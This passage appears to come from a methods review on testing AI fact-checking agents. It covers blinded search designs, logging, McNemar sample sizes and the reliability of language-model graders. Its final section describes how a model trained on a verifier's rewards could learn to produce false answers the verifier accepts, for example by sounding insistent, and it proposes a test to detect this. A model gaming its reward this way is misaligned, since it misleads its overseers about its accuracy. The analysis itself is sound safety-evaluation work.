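Every version would run four queries and pass the same number of documents to the judge. The two-sided version would use two queries for the claim and two against it. The two controls would be a single search and a second look without another search.

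Blinding can't be complete, because a searcher needs some idea of the claim to look for evidence against it. For City A, the blinded searcher could see "the congestion charge cut traffic" but not the 30% figure, the original wording or the draft answer. A fully neutral question would work only with neutral queries, so researchers would have to test it separately. If the same agent searches and judges, it would see the full claim only after its last search.

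| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do refuting queries help? | Refuting with neutral |
| Is it better to search both sides? | Two-sided with refuting, and with neutral |
| Does blinding the searcher help? | Blinded with unblinded |
| Does a fresh judge help? | Separate judge with same judge |
| Does blinding matter less with a fresh judge? | The gain from blinding with each kind of judge |
| Does extra search help by itself? | Neutral queries with the second look, using the same searcher and judge |

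In each of the first four comparisons, testers should hold the other two features constant, then average the differences. The fifth comparison tests for an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on another. Detecting an interaction can take about four times as many claims as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Experiments of this size are practical. Pavlíček and colleagues tested each of three retrieval methods with each of four ways of controlling the search, while keeping the judge and the evidence limit the same. Including four additional conditions, they did 4,688 runs on 293 claims.

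Running many comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% even if none of the designs works. Researchers should name the main comparisons in advance and use a stricter threshold for each test, as Xiao and Yu did.

#### What to record

| Measurement | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Surfacing | Every query and the ranked list of documents it returned |
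| Opening | Every page the agent opened, and the exact passages the judge received |
| Use | Whether the verdict reflects counter-evidence that reached the judge |
| Verdict | The answer before and after any automatic rules, with failures separate from "undecided" |
| Calls spent | Searches, pages opened, model calls, amount of text and the reason for stopping |

The judge's use of evidence is the hardest of these to compare. If refuting queries find counter-evidence for difficult claims that neutral queries miss, the judge may use a smaller share of the evidence it receives simply because those claims are harder. To compare judges fairly, researchers should also give each one the same saved documents.

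### How many claims are enough?

If two designs check the same claims, each claim gets a verdict from both. McNemar's test uses only the claims that one design got right and the other got wrong. It compares the number that the new design got right with the number that the old design got right. If the designs were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to get one of these claims right.

Suppose a new design fixes 10% of answers and breaks 5%. With 100 claims, that is ten fixes and five breaks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. With 470 claims, there would be about 47 fixes and 23 breaks, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

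Let x be the share of answers that the new design fixes and y the share it breaks. The number of claims needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(x + y) + 0.84 × √(x + y − (x − y)²)]² / (x − y)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With x = 0.10 and y = 0.05, the formula gives

n = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475]² / 0.05² ≈ 470

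The exact version of McNemar's test is slightly stricter and needs about 500 claims. Both numbers are much larger than the 100 or so claims in each of the three sets that Pavlíček and colleagues used. They point out that if only 20 answers changed, one design would have to win at least 15 of them for a significant result.

The sample-size calculation for false refutations must count only true claims. If the new design wrongly rejected 4% of all true claims where the old one was right, and accepted 1% where the old one was wrong, a test would need about 430 true claims to detect the increase in false refutations. If only 8% of the claims in the test set were true, the set would need more than 5,000 claims.

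Variation between runs raises the required number further. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their baseline, 11 of 293 answers changed between right and wrong. If the same rate of random change were added to the 10% and 5%, split equally between fixes and breaks, the required number would rise from 470 to about 590.

Near-duplicate claims provide less information than the same number of unrelated claims. The 100 FEVER claims in that study formed only 43 groups of related claims, so the researchers treated each group as a unit when they estimated uncertainty. They also tested their main result on 714 new claims because they had used the original 293 while developing the system.

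### Grading by language models

If a verifier must answer "true", "false" or "undecided", a program can compare its verdict with the correct label. Free-text answers are harder to grade, and many researchers use a language model to grade them.

Researchers should first test the grader on answers whose correct grades they know. Xiao and Yu wrote 330 such answers. Each of the seven language models they tested graded at least 96.7% correctly, while a simple program that couldn't recognise a refusal to choose graded 63.3% correctly. The software around a grader can also cause errors. Xiao and Yu found that some graders had received only the first 2,000 characters of long answers. Regrading 342 affected answers in full changed 35 grades.

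A grader from the same model family as the verifier may make the same mistakes, and so mark the verifier's wrong answers as correct. This is plausible because Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies. Using the same grader for every design doesn't necessarily cancel the bias. In Ravishankara's experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers, and FVA-RAG's prompt encouraged cautious revisions. If GPT-4o tended to give cautious answers higher grades, FVA-RAG would have gained more than the other methods.

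The available checks are fairly reassuring for short answers. In an early version of Xiao and Yu's study, some graders came from the same family as the agent. A grader from another family agreed with 95.6% of their grades, and none of the disagreements were between "correct" and "incorrect". Pagadala and colleagues had a second model grade the main grader's answers, and the two agreed on 94.4% of a wider sample. But shared false beliefs are less likely to affect graders that have the right answer, as Xiao and Yu's did, than a grader that must decide what is true.

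Two models can also agree and both be wrong, so people should check a sample of answers without knowing which design produced each one. The answers where the designs differ are the most useful to check, because they determine the result of McNemar's test. In the example with 470 claims, the designs would differ on only about 70. People should also check some of the other answers, in case the grader missed a difference.

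### When the verdict becomes a training reward

If a developer trains a model by rewarding it for answers that a verifier accepts, the model can learn to produce the kinds of false answer that the verifier misses. A fixed test may then overstate how reliable the verifier is.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false answers in a test. During training, a model writes eight answers to a hard question, all of them false. If the verifier's errors are independent, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that it will accept at least one of them. Training will then reinforce whatever made that answer pass. As the model changes, the verifier may accept far more than 10% of its false answers.

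The evidence that wording can exploit a verifier in this way is indirect. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment with supplied passages, a user who insisted on a wrong answer often swayed Nemotron, although the passages stayed the same. A model rewarded by a similar judge might learn to sound insistent, but the experiment didn't train a model on the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show that this would happen. *Checking the Checkers* found that most such verifiers were lenient, which adds to the concern.

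CAFE lets the feedback develop along with the search agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, 7.7% of the agent's answers were exactly correct with this method, compared with 6.8% with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The difference is small, and it measures the agent's accuracy, not how often the feedback rewarded false answers.

A better test would repeatedly sample new answers from the model during training and have people check the ones the verifier accepted. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises while the share of accepted answers that are true falls, the model is learning to pass the verifier's check without becoming more accurate.
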